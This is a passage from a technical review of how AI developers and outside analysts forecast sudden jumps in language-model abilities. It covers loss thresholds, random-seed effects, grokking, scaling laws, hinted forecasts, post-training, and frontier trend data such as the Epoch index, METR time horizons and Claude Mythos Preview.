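Du and colleagues also checked whether scoring was responsible. On the exam questions, the probability of the correct answer stayed at chance level until the loss reached the same threshold. The Brier score did improve earlier, but only towards the value that a model gets by giving each of four options a probability of 25%:

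(1 − 0.25)² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75.

A model can therefore improve its Brier score just by becoming less confident in wrong answers, without learning anything about the subject. This may explain some of the smooth progress that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo found with this score.

If a loss threshold exists, a developer who knows it can predict when a new model will cross it, because pretraining loss is fairly predictable. The developer can find the threshold only after some model has crossed it, but that model can be small. The smallest of the three main models that Du and colleagues tracked began to improve at the same loss as the two larger ones, although it had 1.5 billion parameters and took about one eighteenth as much computing power to train as the largest.

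The figure of 2.2 applies only to models trained on the same text and using the same tokens, since loss values are not comparable otherwise. Researchers also cannot use the threshold for one test to work out the threshold for a harder test that no model has passed. The link between loss and ability is often less regular than in these experiments. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of 46 tasks.

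### Chance differences between training runs

Researchers usually train one model of each size, so a jump in ability between two sizes might be partly luck. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training 200 small models of each size to add numbers. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which sets a model's initial weights and the order of its training data. The researchers trained the models on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers.

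At many sizes, the scores formed two clusters, one of models that could add the longer numbers and one of models that mostly could not. As the models grew, the share of successful runs and the average score rose gradually, but the most common score jumped when the successful cluster became the larger one.

Suppose the chance that a training run produces an ability is 10%, 30%, 60% and 90% at four increasing model sizes. A researcher who trains one model of each size will most likely see two failures followed by two successes. The ability will seem to appear suddenly at the third size, but another researcher using different seeds might see it appear at the second or fourth.

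The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure of error, so all-or-nothing scoring can't fully explain them. There was also a real threshold at three layers, where highly successful runs abruptly began to appear, although most runs succeeded only in larger models.

Training a large language model 80 times would cost too much, so the researchers took a finished one, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and replaced its last attention layer and output layer with random weights. They then retrained it on a mixture of news and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and repeated the process with 80 seeds. With 5% MMLU questions, most of the models scored near zero because they had not learned to answer in the required format. With 10%, some still scored near zero, while others scored at or above chance. With more than 20%, all of them scored around or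 above chance. Part of the apparent jump in knowledge therefore came from learning the answer format.

The models' ordinary training loss showed no such split, so a developer tracking only the loss would have had little sign that the runs differed. Larger models were not always more consistent. In a test of English grammar, three-layer models mostly scored around 70%. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some had learned the wrong rule and scored zero.

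By training many small models with different seeds, a developer can predict the probability of a jump, but not whether a particular run will show it. Even a few successes are an early warning, but if only 5% of runs succeed, the developer must train 59 models for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. It is also uncertain how far the results apply to the largest models, which companies can't afford to train dozens of times.

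### Progress hidden inside the network

A network can make progress that doesn't show in its answers. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later learns to handle new ones. They trained a one-layer network to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours, where 93 + 40 gives 20. The network trained on 30% of the possible pairs and soon answered all of those correctly, but it did badly on the rest until it had gone through the training set about 10,000 times. Its accuracy on new pairs then rose to nearly 100%.

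Nanda and colleagues worked out how the finished network adds. It represents each number as a rotation around a circle and combines the two rotations. Its score for each possible answer c is roughly a weighted sum, over five values of k that they called key frequencies, of

cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113).

Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. When the researchers removed the key frequencies, the network did no better than chance. Removing the other frequencies slightly improved its performance.

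This gave two measures of hidden progress. The loss with only the key frequencies kept measures how well the general method works by itself, and the loss with them removed measures how much the network still relies on memory. Both changed steadily before the jump. The network first memorised the examples, then gradually built the general method alongside the memorised answers. Accuracy on new pairs jumped only near the end, as a training rule that favours small weights removed the memorised answers.

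Someone who tracked these measures during training could have seen the jump coming. But Nanda and colleagues found the key frequencies by studying a network that had already learned to add. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) points out that the measures don't transfer easily to other tasks. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) needed a different measure for multiplication than for addition, even on the same kind of clock.

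Hidden progress can also occur without memorisation. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models on ten tasks, such as adding binary numbers and searching networks, and showed them each example at most once. On six of the tasks, the loss barely moved or fell slowly as computing power increased, then dropped sharply. The choice of scoring method cannot easily explain these drops, because loss is the smooth measure that critics of emergence recommend.

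The researchers looked inside the models for intermediate results that a standard method would need, such as the digit carried from one column to the next. They found several before the loss dropped, and called them quiet features. Removing the carried digit from a finished model that added 16-bit numbers raised its loss from less than one in a billion to 0.03, while removing random information had almost no effect. A developer who knows the steps of a task could look for such intermediate results in models that still fail at it. But finding them wouldn't show when the ability will appear. Many quiet features also faded after the drop, perhaps because the models had learned another method.

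There is some evidence that models trained on ordinary text also change abruptly. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports breaks at the same point in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary.

### Combinations of skills

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation for why average loss falls smoothly while particular abilities appear suddenly. It proposes that a model's knowledge consists of many separate skills, each of which the model either has or lacks, and that models learn the most frequently used skills first.

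Suppose the skill ranked k comes up with a frequency proportional to 1/k², and that each use of a missing skill costs the same amount of loss. After a model has learned the first n skills, the loss still to be removed is proportional to

1/(n + 1)² + 1/(n + 2)² + … ≈ 1/n.

The loss then follows a smooth power law even though the model learns each skill in a single step. The model cannot do a task that requires the skills ranked 10, 200 and 5,000 until it learns the last of them. Learning that skill removes only about one five-thousandth of the remaining loss, too little to notice on the loss curve, as with the three-digit sums.

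Michaud and colleagues confirmed the prediction on artificial data. They also sorted a language model's predictions into skills using its gradients, which show how training on a piece of text would change the model's weights. They tentatively found that the frequencies of these skills roughly followed the expected power law. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory accurately predicts how fast loss falls with model size but usually underestimates how fast it falls during training. The paper's alternative seems to fit published results better, though neither fits every case.

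If the theory is right, developers could predict some jumps by testing the component skills separately. But they would need to know which skills the task requires, and a new task may depend on one nobody has thought to test. Looking at the loss on individual tokens may help, since *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) made better forecasts from individual losses than from the average.

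Tests of component skills can also distinguish models that all score zero on the full task. If the task requires five skills, a model that has four and a model that has none will both fail it, but the first is much closer to a jump.

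## Forecasting a larger model's abilities from smaller ones

Developers can train a series of small models, measure how they improve with size, and extend the trend to a model they have not built yet. The trend is smoothest for pretraining loss, so most forecasts start there. Predicting a model's score on a useful task from its loss is much harder.

### Scaling laws for loss

A scaling law is a formula for how a model improves as developers put more into training it. The standard one for loss comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

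L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because the next word isn't always predictable. The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from too little text. Researchers train many models with different values of N and D, then choose the five constants that best fit the final losses.

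According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, a fit to more than 400 models gave A ≈ 406.4, B ≈ 410.7, α ≈ 0.34 and β ≈ 0.28. Chinchilla, the model that made the formula well known, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With these constants, its limited size added 0.08 to its loss and its limited text added 0.16. Training takes about 6ND floating-point operations (FLOPs), so ten times the computing power would allow 3.16 times as many parameters and tokens. The two terms would shrink to 0.06 and 0.12, lowering the loss by about 0.07. Adding parameters alone could lower Chinchilla's loss by at most 0.08.

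The formula is mainly a tool for dividing a computing budget between parameters and training text, and it is less reliable for long-range forecasts. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula's predictions got worse as the gap in computing power grew between the models used to fit it and the target model.

OpenAI had more success with a simpler law that predicts loss, L, from computing power, C, alone. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes fitting L(C) = aC^b + c to models that used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. OpenAI made its prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any results from that run, and the prediction closely matched GPT-4's final loss on the company's own code.

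### Early forecasts of task scores

OpenAI also forecast how many programming problems GPT-4 would solve in HumanEval, a set of short coding exercises. It used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power and assumed that

−(average of ln pass rate) = a/C^k,

where the pass rate is the share of attempts that solve a given problem. Suppose the left-hand side is 4 for a small model and halves with every hundredfold increase in computing power. A typical pass rate then goes from 1.8% to 14%, 37% and 61%. The formula can therefore describe a steep rise in the pass rate as steady progress on another scale.

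The forecasts were accurate for most of the problems, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. But the method requires every model in the series to solve each problem at least once in a large number of attempts, and OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, where a capability jump was most likely. The report also describes a trend that reversed on a task called Hindsight Neglect, which asks whether a bet was wise regardless of how it turned out. Earlier models did worse as they got larger, but GPT-4 did far better.

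*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta forecast the test scores of its largest Llama 3 model in two steps. Meta first trained small models with up to 10²² FLOPs and fitted a line relating training compute to the probability the models gave to the correct answers on a test. It then fitted an S-shaped curve relating that probability to the test score. The largest model was trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, and its score on the ARC Challenge science questions was only slightly higher than forecast.

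Only the first step had to extrapolate across the full gap of nearly four orders of magnitude. For the second, Meta also included its older Llama 2 models, the largest of which used about 1/45 as much computing power as the new model. Meta therefore already knew how fairly strong models scored, whereas a developer trying to predict an entirely new ability would not have that information.

Few organisations can afford to train a whole series of models. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used about 100 public ones instead. Models from different developers get different results from the same computing power, so the researchers replaced computing power with measures of general ability. They took the scores of 77 pretrained models on standard tests and combined them into three composite scores, which accounted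 for about 97% of the variation between models. The first, roughly an average of all the tests, accounted for nearly 80%. Within each developer's family of models, the composite scores rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of computing power. The researchers then predicted performance on a harder task from

log-odds of success = w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + w₃S₃ + b,

where S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the composite scores. They chose the weights using weaker models and tested the formula on stronger ones.

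Ruan and colleagues accurately predicted performance on tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, including three-digit subtraction and unscrambling words, often from weaker models that scored only slightly above chance. They published their formulas in May 2024 and tested them that September on 20 newer models. The formulas still worked well. They also predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent from the results of weaker models.

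That last prediction, however, used GPT-4's own scores on simpler tests. The method is therefore useful for estimating results on a test that is expensive to run. A developer who has not yet trained the model would also have to forecast its scores on the simpler tests, which would add another source of error.

### How often the trends hold

Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 tasks and found that only 18 improved predictably as loss fell. They counted a task as predictable only if its scores formed a nearly straight line when plotted against a simple transformation of the loss. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell, varied too much to show a clear pattern, showed no trend, or jumped. Some of these may follow a more complicated curve, but such curves are harder to extend to larger models.

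Lourie and colleagues also found that the choice of text for measuring loss can reverse a comparison between training datasets. They compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, using scores on CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation. When loss was measured on C4, the RedPajama models reached good scores at a higher loss, so RedPajama looked like the better training data, but C4 looked better when loss was measured on computer code. This is probably because C4 contains much less code than RedPajama, so a model trained on C4 needs more training or more parameters to reach the same loss on code, and by then it is also better at conversation.

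Small differences between studies also affected the trends. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, followed a clean trend in one project but rose and fell in another, which used fewer answer choices. The analysis relied on existing data from these two projects. Lourie and colleagues say better methods might make more tasks predictable.

Researchers at Apple reached a more optimistic conclusion five months later. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped the loss and fitted accuracy directly to computing power. Their formula resembles OpenAI's:

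−ln Q = A/C^α,

where Q is accuracy on the whole test. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled accuracy so that guessing counts as zero and a perfect score as one.

Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula to models trained with up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs and predicted scores for models trained with up to 6.7 times as many. The average error over 12 tests was 2 percentage points, ranging from 0.5 on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In a comparison with two versions of the two-step method, the direct formula had an average error of 1.5 points, while the two-step versions had average errors of 4.4 and 4.7. They attribute the difference to errors in the first step carrying over into the second.

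The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The Apple researchers trained all their models the same way, fixed the ratio of tokens to parameters for this test, and left out results less than 5 points above chance. Under those conditions, an ability that small models already have tends to grow predictably over a modest range. When the researchers trained models on C4 alone, scores on coding and mathematics stayed at chance, so they could not fit the formula to those scores.

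Forecasts also depend on how close the smaller models are to the target in computing power. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) used smaller and partly trained models to predict how often a 12-billion-parameter model would solve mathematics problems. Forecasts based on computing power became reliable only when the largest fitted model had used at least about a hundredth of the target's. A second formula, based on the probability of a correct written solution, had constants that changed much less, even when it was fitted to models that used 100,000 times less computing power than the target. But its forecasts were only about as accurate as the others.

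Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) looked for better signals than average loss in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*. They had models read expert solutions and recorded statistics such as how often the expert's next token was among the model's top five guesses. They combined these statistics into a score, and its ranking of 18 reasoning models had an average correlation of 0.81 with the models' ranking on difficult tests, compared with 0.36 for loss on web text. In a separate test, the statistics roughly halved the error of forecasts across an 18-fold increase in computing power.

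Hu and colleagues trained a neural network to learn the shape of the trends from past training runs, rather than choosing a formula themselves. After seeing the first fifth of a new run, the network forecast accuracy on 66 tasks for the rest of the run with an average error of 2.0 points. A standard S-shaped formula was off by 3.6 points, even though the researchers gave it the true future loss. But the network can only forecast a run that is already under way.

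### Fine-tuning small models to move the threshold

If every small model scores at chance on a task, researchers can try to make the ability appear earlier by finetuning the models on that task. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that finetuned models begin to improve at a higher pretraining loss than models given only a few examples in the prompt. Finetuning on more examples made the improvement begin earlier.

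They described each curve with a flat section followed by a straight rise:

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B.

Here L is the model's pretraining loss, B is the score at chance, and E is the threshold below which the loss must fall before the score rises. For D training examples, they assumed that the threshold follows

E(D) = k × (ln D)^α + C.

The researchers fine-tuned models on several different numbers of examples and fitted a curve relating the number of examples to the loss at which the ability appears. They then extended the curve down to the handful of examples that would fit in a prompt, to forecast the loss at which a model will gain the ability without any fine-tuning.

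Snell and colleagues tested the method on four tasks using OpenLLaMA, a family of open models. They fitted the curves to partly trained versions of the 3-billion-parameter model, which scored at or near chance, and checked the forecasts against the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models. All four predicted thresholds were within 0.1 of the true loss, and some were much closer. An error of 0.1 can still be large in practice, because by the standard formula, with the constants given earlier, lowering the loss of a 3-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens by that amount would take about five times as much computing power.

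The researchers then removed the strongest models from the fit to see how early a forecast could succeed. On MMLU and GSM8K, they could predict the threshold from models that had used about a quarter of the computing power of the first model to pass it. On the other two tasks, they needed models that had used about half. OpenAI's coding forecast spanned a 1,000-fold difference in computing power, but it concerned problems that small models could already solve.

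Snell and colleagues also used fine-tuning to forecast the size at which Llama 2 models would begin to improve on APPS, a test of programming problems. Even the largest of the three Llama 2 models, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16% of the problems. The researchers estimated that improvement would begin at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. Meta never released a Llama 2 model of that size, so the forecast is hard to check.

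### Hinted scaling laws

Van Adrichem and colleagues make the test easier instead of changing the model. They do this in three ways:

- In truncation, they show the model the first part of a correct solution, reworded so that it does not reveal the final answer.
- In masking, they show the whole solution with a random selection of words hidden.
- In logit mixing, they add a stronger model's next-token scores to those of the model being tested, multiplied by the hint level H.

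For truncation and masking, H is the share of the solution that the model can see. With all three methods, H = 0 is the original test.

The researchers fit a single curve to the results of all the small models at every hint level:

accuracy = max(F, l + (u − l) × σ(a × s + b × H + c)).

s is the base-10 logarithm of computing power or of the number of parameters, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. F is the score of models too weak to make any progress, l and u are the lower and upper limits of the S-shaped part, and a, b and c are fitted constants. Setting H to zero and s to the size of the planned model gives the forecast.

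The formula assumes that hints and training compute can replace each other at a fixed rate. If b is four times a, seeing another quarter of the solution raises the score as much as a tenfold increase in compute. A model trained with 10²⁰ FLOPs and shown three quarters of each solution should score the same as a model trained with 10²³ FLOPs and shown nothing. The small model's results with hints therefore help predict a much larger model's results without them.

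The most demanding test used Delphi, a series of open models trained with 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOPs. On GSM8K, the models below 10²² FLOPs scored between 0.5% and 2%, and the largest scored 25.9%. With logit mixing, a curve fitted to models of at most 10²⁰ FLOPs forecast the largest model's score to within 3 percentage points. An ordinary S-shaped curve fitted to the same models gave a forecast 13 points too low, and adding models of up to 10²² FLOPs only reduced that error to 12 points.

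The researchers also used truncation and masking, and averaged the two forecasts. The median error was 4.3 points, compared with 21 for ordinary curves, across Delphi and four families of post-trained models on school mathematics, competition mathematics and the expert questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The ordinary curves sometimes failed badly because scores near zero hardly constrain them. One curve, fitted to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models, predicted a score of nearly 100% for a larger model that scored 12%. The hinted forecast was off by 3 points.

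These figures exclude every combination of test and model family in which all the models scored zero without hints. Van Adrichem and colleagues call prediction trivial in those cases, but a developer would not know in advance that the larger model would also score zero. A method that often predicted abilities that never appeared could therefore still look good in this comparison. The researchers also excluded combinations in which every model scored above zero, since ordinary forecasts can use the trend in those scores.

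Random variation between training runs also affects the forecasts. The logit-mixing forecasts had an average error of 10.2 points with one training run at each level of computing power. The error fell to 3.3 points when the researchers trained several models with different random seeds at most of the levels and averaged their scores.

The methods also need correct solutions with the reasoning written out. Researchers have these for school mathematics but may not for problems at the limit of human knowledge, where a forecast would be especially valuable. Weak models may also benefit little from a solution. Delphi models trained with less than 10²² FLOPs got at most 12% of the problems right when given the whole solution with the answer removed. Logit mixing helps such models more, but it requires a stronger model that divides text into the same tokens. In the Delphi test, the stronger model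 was a finished 8-billion-parameter Llama model with the solution in its prompt.

### After further training

A forecast for a pretrained model leaves out whatever post-training adds. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used the scores of several thousand open models to estimate how high good post-training can raise a model's score. For a given amount of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed. At 10²⁴ FLOPs, it was 54% on the hardest problems in MATH, a competition mathematics test, and 83% on a test of following instructions. Pretrained models were already close to this level on tests of knowledge, but far below it in mathematics and instruction following.

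On four of the six tests, the level estimated from one period's models held for the next period's. In mathematics, newer models kept exceeding the estimated level without more pretraining, so a forecast based on the best methods then available would have been too low. Zhang and colleagues compared periods only at amounts of computing power that both periods covered, so these results concern changes over time, not extrapolation to larger models.

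Reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful answers, so its effect depends on which problems the model can already solve at least occasionally. Suppose two models each get 1% of their answers right. One always solves the same 1 problem in 100 and never solves the rest, while the other has a 1% chance of solving each problem on any attempt. The first model will never earn a reward on 99% of the problems, but the second will earn one on every problem given enough attempts. Researchers can distinguish the two with pass@k, the probability of at least one success in k attempts. At k = 100, the first model scores 1% and the second 63%.

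*Primitives and Paths* (2026) reviews work showing that the same post-training can have different results depending on pretraining, and that pretraining loss alone doesn't account for the difference. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that pretrained models with a higher pass@k, the chance of solving a problem at least once in k attempts, generally also had a higher pass@k after reinforcement learning. On GSM8K, reinforcement learning raised both pass@1 and pass@32, so it made existing successes more frequent and also enabled the models to solve problems they could rarely solve before.

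Pretraining loss can still help predict later performance. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that it predicted pass@k after fine-tuning well across 36 training runs, especially for large k. The fine-tuning scores that developers often use to choose a model for reinforcement learning can be misleading. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) reports that repeating fine-tuning data more times could raise a model's score after fine-tuning but lower its score after reinforcement learning.

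Once reinforcement learning has begun, developers can extend its own trend. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) describes this trend with an S-shaped curve:

score = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the amount of computing at which the score is halfway between R₀ and A, and B sets how steep the curve is. The formula works best without the earliest part of the run, so the researchers usually began their fits after about 1,500 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor). They tested it on problems like those in the training data, so the tests don't show how well it would predict other abilities.

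A curve can match all the measurements and still give a poor forecast. Suppose a model starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 60%, and reaches the halfway point after 9,000 GPU-hours, with B = 1. Its scores over the first three measurements fit a straight line on a logarithmic scale just as well:

| GPU-hours | S-shaped curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 (measured) | 30% | 30% |
| 9,000 (measured) | 40% | 40% |
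| 27,000 (measured) | 50% | 50% |
| 81,000 (forecast) | 56% | 60% |
| 243,000 (forecast) | 59% | 70% |

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports this problem in real models. Both kinds of curve closely matched the scores they were fitted to, but which one gave the better forecast varied between training runs and tests. The average over five tests was also smoother than some of the individual results, so a forecast can be good for the average but poor for a particular ability.

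Predicting which problems a model will learn to solve through reinforcement learning is harder still before any such training has been done. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) studied mathematics problems that two small models solved in less than 10% of attempts. Separate runs of reinforcement learning tended to improve the same problems. Results from models that had already been trained this way predicted the improvements better than signals available beforehand, such as the original model's success rate. The first run on a new pretrained model is therefore likely to be the hardest to forecast. For one of the two models, part of the gain on many problems came from learning to finish with a final answer rather than from better mathematics.

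### Long agent tasks

Nearly all these forecasts concern questions that a model answers in a single response. Ruan and colleagues predicted agent scores, but they tested those predictions only on the top 10% of models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. An agent that works for hours has to combine many skills, and Snell and colleagues warn that in such cases fine-tuning on the task may do less to make the ability appear early.

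Errors compound over many independent steps, so raising an agent's success rate per step from 99% to 99.5% would nearly triple the share of 200-step tasks it finishes. Few of the forecasting methods are accurate to half a percentage point, and post-training could easily change the per-step success rate by more than that.

Measuring the trend is expensive too. Van Adrichem and colleagues estimate that a single attempt at AISI's simulated network attacks costs $3,000 to $5,000 with a leading model, so few developers could run hundreds of attempts at each of several model sizes. They suggest adapting hints to agent tasks by replaying the first part of a successful attempt and letting a weaker model finish. They have not tested this, and it would require at least one successful attempt.

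## How well jumps at the frontier were foreseen

Outsiders rarely have a series of models trained the same way at different sizes, so they usually plot the scores of released models against their release dates and extend the line. Such forecasts have been accurate while the pace of progress stayed the same, but far off when it changed.

### Two measures of progress

A single benchmark can't show a trend over several years, because early models score near zero on it and later ones score near the maximum. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, therefore combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* puts the number at nearly 40. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which gives each model m a capability C, and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α:

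score of m on b = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)),

where σ is the same S-shaped function as in the hinted scaling laws. Epoch chooses all the values together so that the formula comes as close as possible to the known scores. Two models can then share a scale even if they never took the same test, provided that other models link the tests they did take. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

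The formula also shows why easy benchmarks hide differences between models. Suppose α is 0.2 and two models have capabilities of 150 and 156. On a benchmark with difficulty 130, they score 98.2% and 99.5%, a gap that a few faulty questions could hide. On a benchmark with difficulty 155, they score 27% and 55%.

METR measures the length of the tasks that a model can complete. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and has the model attempt the same ones. The 50% time horizon is the human working time at which the model's fitted success rate is 50%. If h is the horizon and t is the time a person needs, then

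odds of success = (h/t)^β,

where β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of four hours and β = 1, the model succeeds at 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. The example in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the method's developers, is Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. The figure describes how hard the tasks are for people. The model may finish them much faster.

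### The 2024 acceleration

A curve with enough adjustable constants can be made to show an acceleration in almost any data. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) guards against this by testing eight curves on data they were not fitted to. The curves range from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date. The researchers fitted each curve to the early models, measured its error over the next six months, then added one more model and repeated the process.

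Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the index, the time horizon and a combined mathematics score. Overall, the trends were best described by two separate lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before answering. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, WeirdML, gives models five attempts to write working code without outside tools. It showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

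The estimated date and size of the break depend on how analysts fit the trend lines. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that growth in the index sped up by 90% in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15, and that growth in the time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. Epoch AI warns that its estimates for models from before 2023 are very uncertain. When it separated reasoning models from the others, it found that the best reasoning models gained 14 points a year and the others gained 6.

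For the time horizon, *METR Time Horizons* describes a larger change than 40%. METR originally estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months. It noted that the horizon might have been doubling every three to five months since 2024, but it had data from only six models for that period. An update with more models put the recent doubling time at about three and a half months. Over two years, doubling every seven months gives an 11-fold increase, while doubling every three and a half months gives a 116-fold increase.

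Epoch's published scores show how much a forecast depends on which trend it extends. Starting from GPT-4.5's score of 137.6 in February 2025 and adding 6 points a year gives about 145 by June 2026. The best score that month was 162.5, for Claude Fable 5. A line through the scores of two reasoning models, o1-mini in September 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025, reaches 162.4 on the same date. The close agreement is partly luck, since the 90% interval for Fable 5 runs from 159 to 166, and Epoch recalculates old scores as new results come in. But the trend among reasoning models clearly held for the ten months after GPT-5.

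The acceleration may also have been less general than the combined trend suggests. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that mainly OpenAI's models sped up in 2024. Anthropic's sped up in late 2025, also by a factor of about two. On this reading, each company's progress sped up once, when it began large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning. A forecaster who tracked only the best score from any company would see the leader's trend and could miss a competitor about to speed up.

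Epoch AI introduced its index after the 2024 break, so it could not have been used to warn of it at the time. The index might be more useful next time. Epoch's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports simulations in which the method reliably detected a twofold acceleration within two to three months. However, real benchmarks are less orderly than simulated ones, and even quick detection comes after the first faster-than-expected models exist.

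### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected organisations, because of what the company called a leap in its ability to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic tracks its models with its own version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. That version covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, according to Epoch's notes on Anthropic's report about the model. Few results link the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so the scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's.

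Anthropic measured the acceleration with a slope ratio. It split the trend at an earlier model and divided the slope after the split by the slope before it:

| Split at | Points a year before | Points a year after | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The ratio is so sensitive because a single model can largely determine the later slope. Suppose the trend is 15 points a year and one new model lands 6 points above it. If the split comes a year before that model, the later slope is 21 points a year and the ratio is 1.4. If the split comes only two months before the same model, the slope is 51 points a year and the ratio is 3.4.

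The next release was better evidence of a jump by one model than of a faster pace for all of them. Claude Opus 4.7, released nine days after Mythos Preview was announced, scored 1 point above the old trend. Mythos Preview had scored 5.8 points above it, or about five months of progress at the old pace. Later models gave more support to a lasting change. According to Globaia's summary of an assessment METR published in November 2026, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a one-time jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fit the data well. The graph has too few models to show which explanation is right.

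Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks into a separate index of hacking ability. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the index's trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

Other analysts had seen no jump. *How good is Mythos?* compared published scores and found that Mythos Preview was on trend in cybersecurity, or ahead by a few weeks, and essentially tied with GPT-5.5. Its largest lead was about three months, on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Pro. Todd likewise wrote that outsiders placed the model on trend on the public index, although Anthropic's version of the index showed about six months of progress in 2.2 months. A reader replied that both conclusions came from the same Anthropic data.

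Epoch found two reasons for the disagreement about cybersecurity. Some testers had used an early checkpoint, saved partway through development, which was close to GPT-5.5, but the version that Anthropic's partners received in April was much stronger. The best models were also already close to the highest achievable score on many of the benchmarks. On CyberGym, where models try to crash programs using descriptions of known flaws, Epoch estimates that about 5% of the descriptions are too vague to use, so a perfect model would score about 95%. The gap between the models became visible on newer and harder tests, such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym. In one of AISI's simulated networks, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three out of ten tries, and no other model had completed it in ten attempts.

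The jump was clear in exploiting flaws but not in finding them. Across 21 organisations, reports of serious flaws exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May, but Anthropic had provided up to $100 million in credits for the search. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, a widely used program that its maintainers had already checked with other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. A developer who asks only whether "cyber ability" jumped would therefore get a different answer depending on whether the tests cover finding flaws or exploiting them.

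### The companies' loss records

Measuring pretraining loss does not require anyone to write harder questions, as benchmarks do once they saturate. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, gives the pretraining losses of 13 models that the company had trained since GPT-3.5. Each figure is an average over the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. Pachocki proposed loss as a measure that companies could compare and use in shared safety standards.

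*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures, leaving out an internal model. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The typical probability given to the correct token grew by about 2% a year before the change and at a rate of about 17% a year after it. Extending the usual scaling laws with steady growth in computing power would not have predicted this acceleration, because under those laws such growth makes loss fall more and more slowly.

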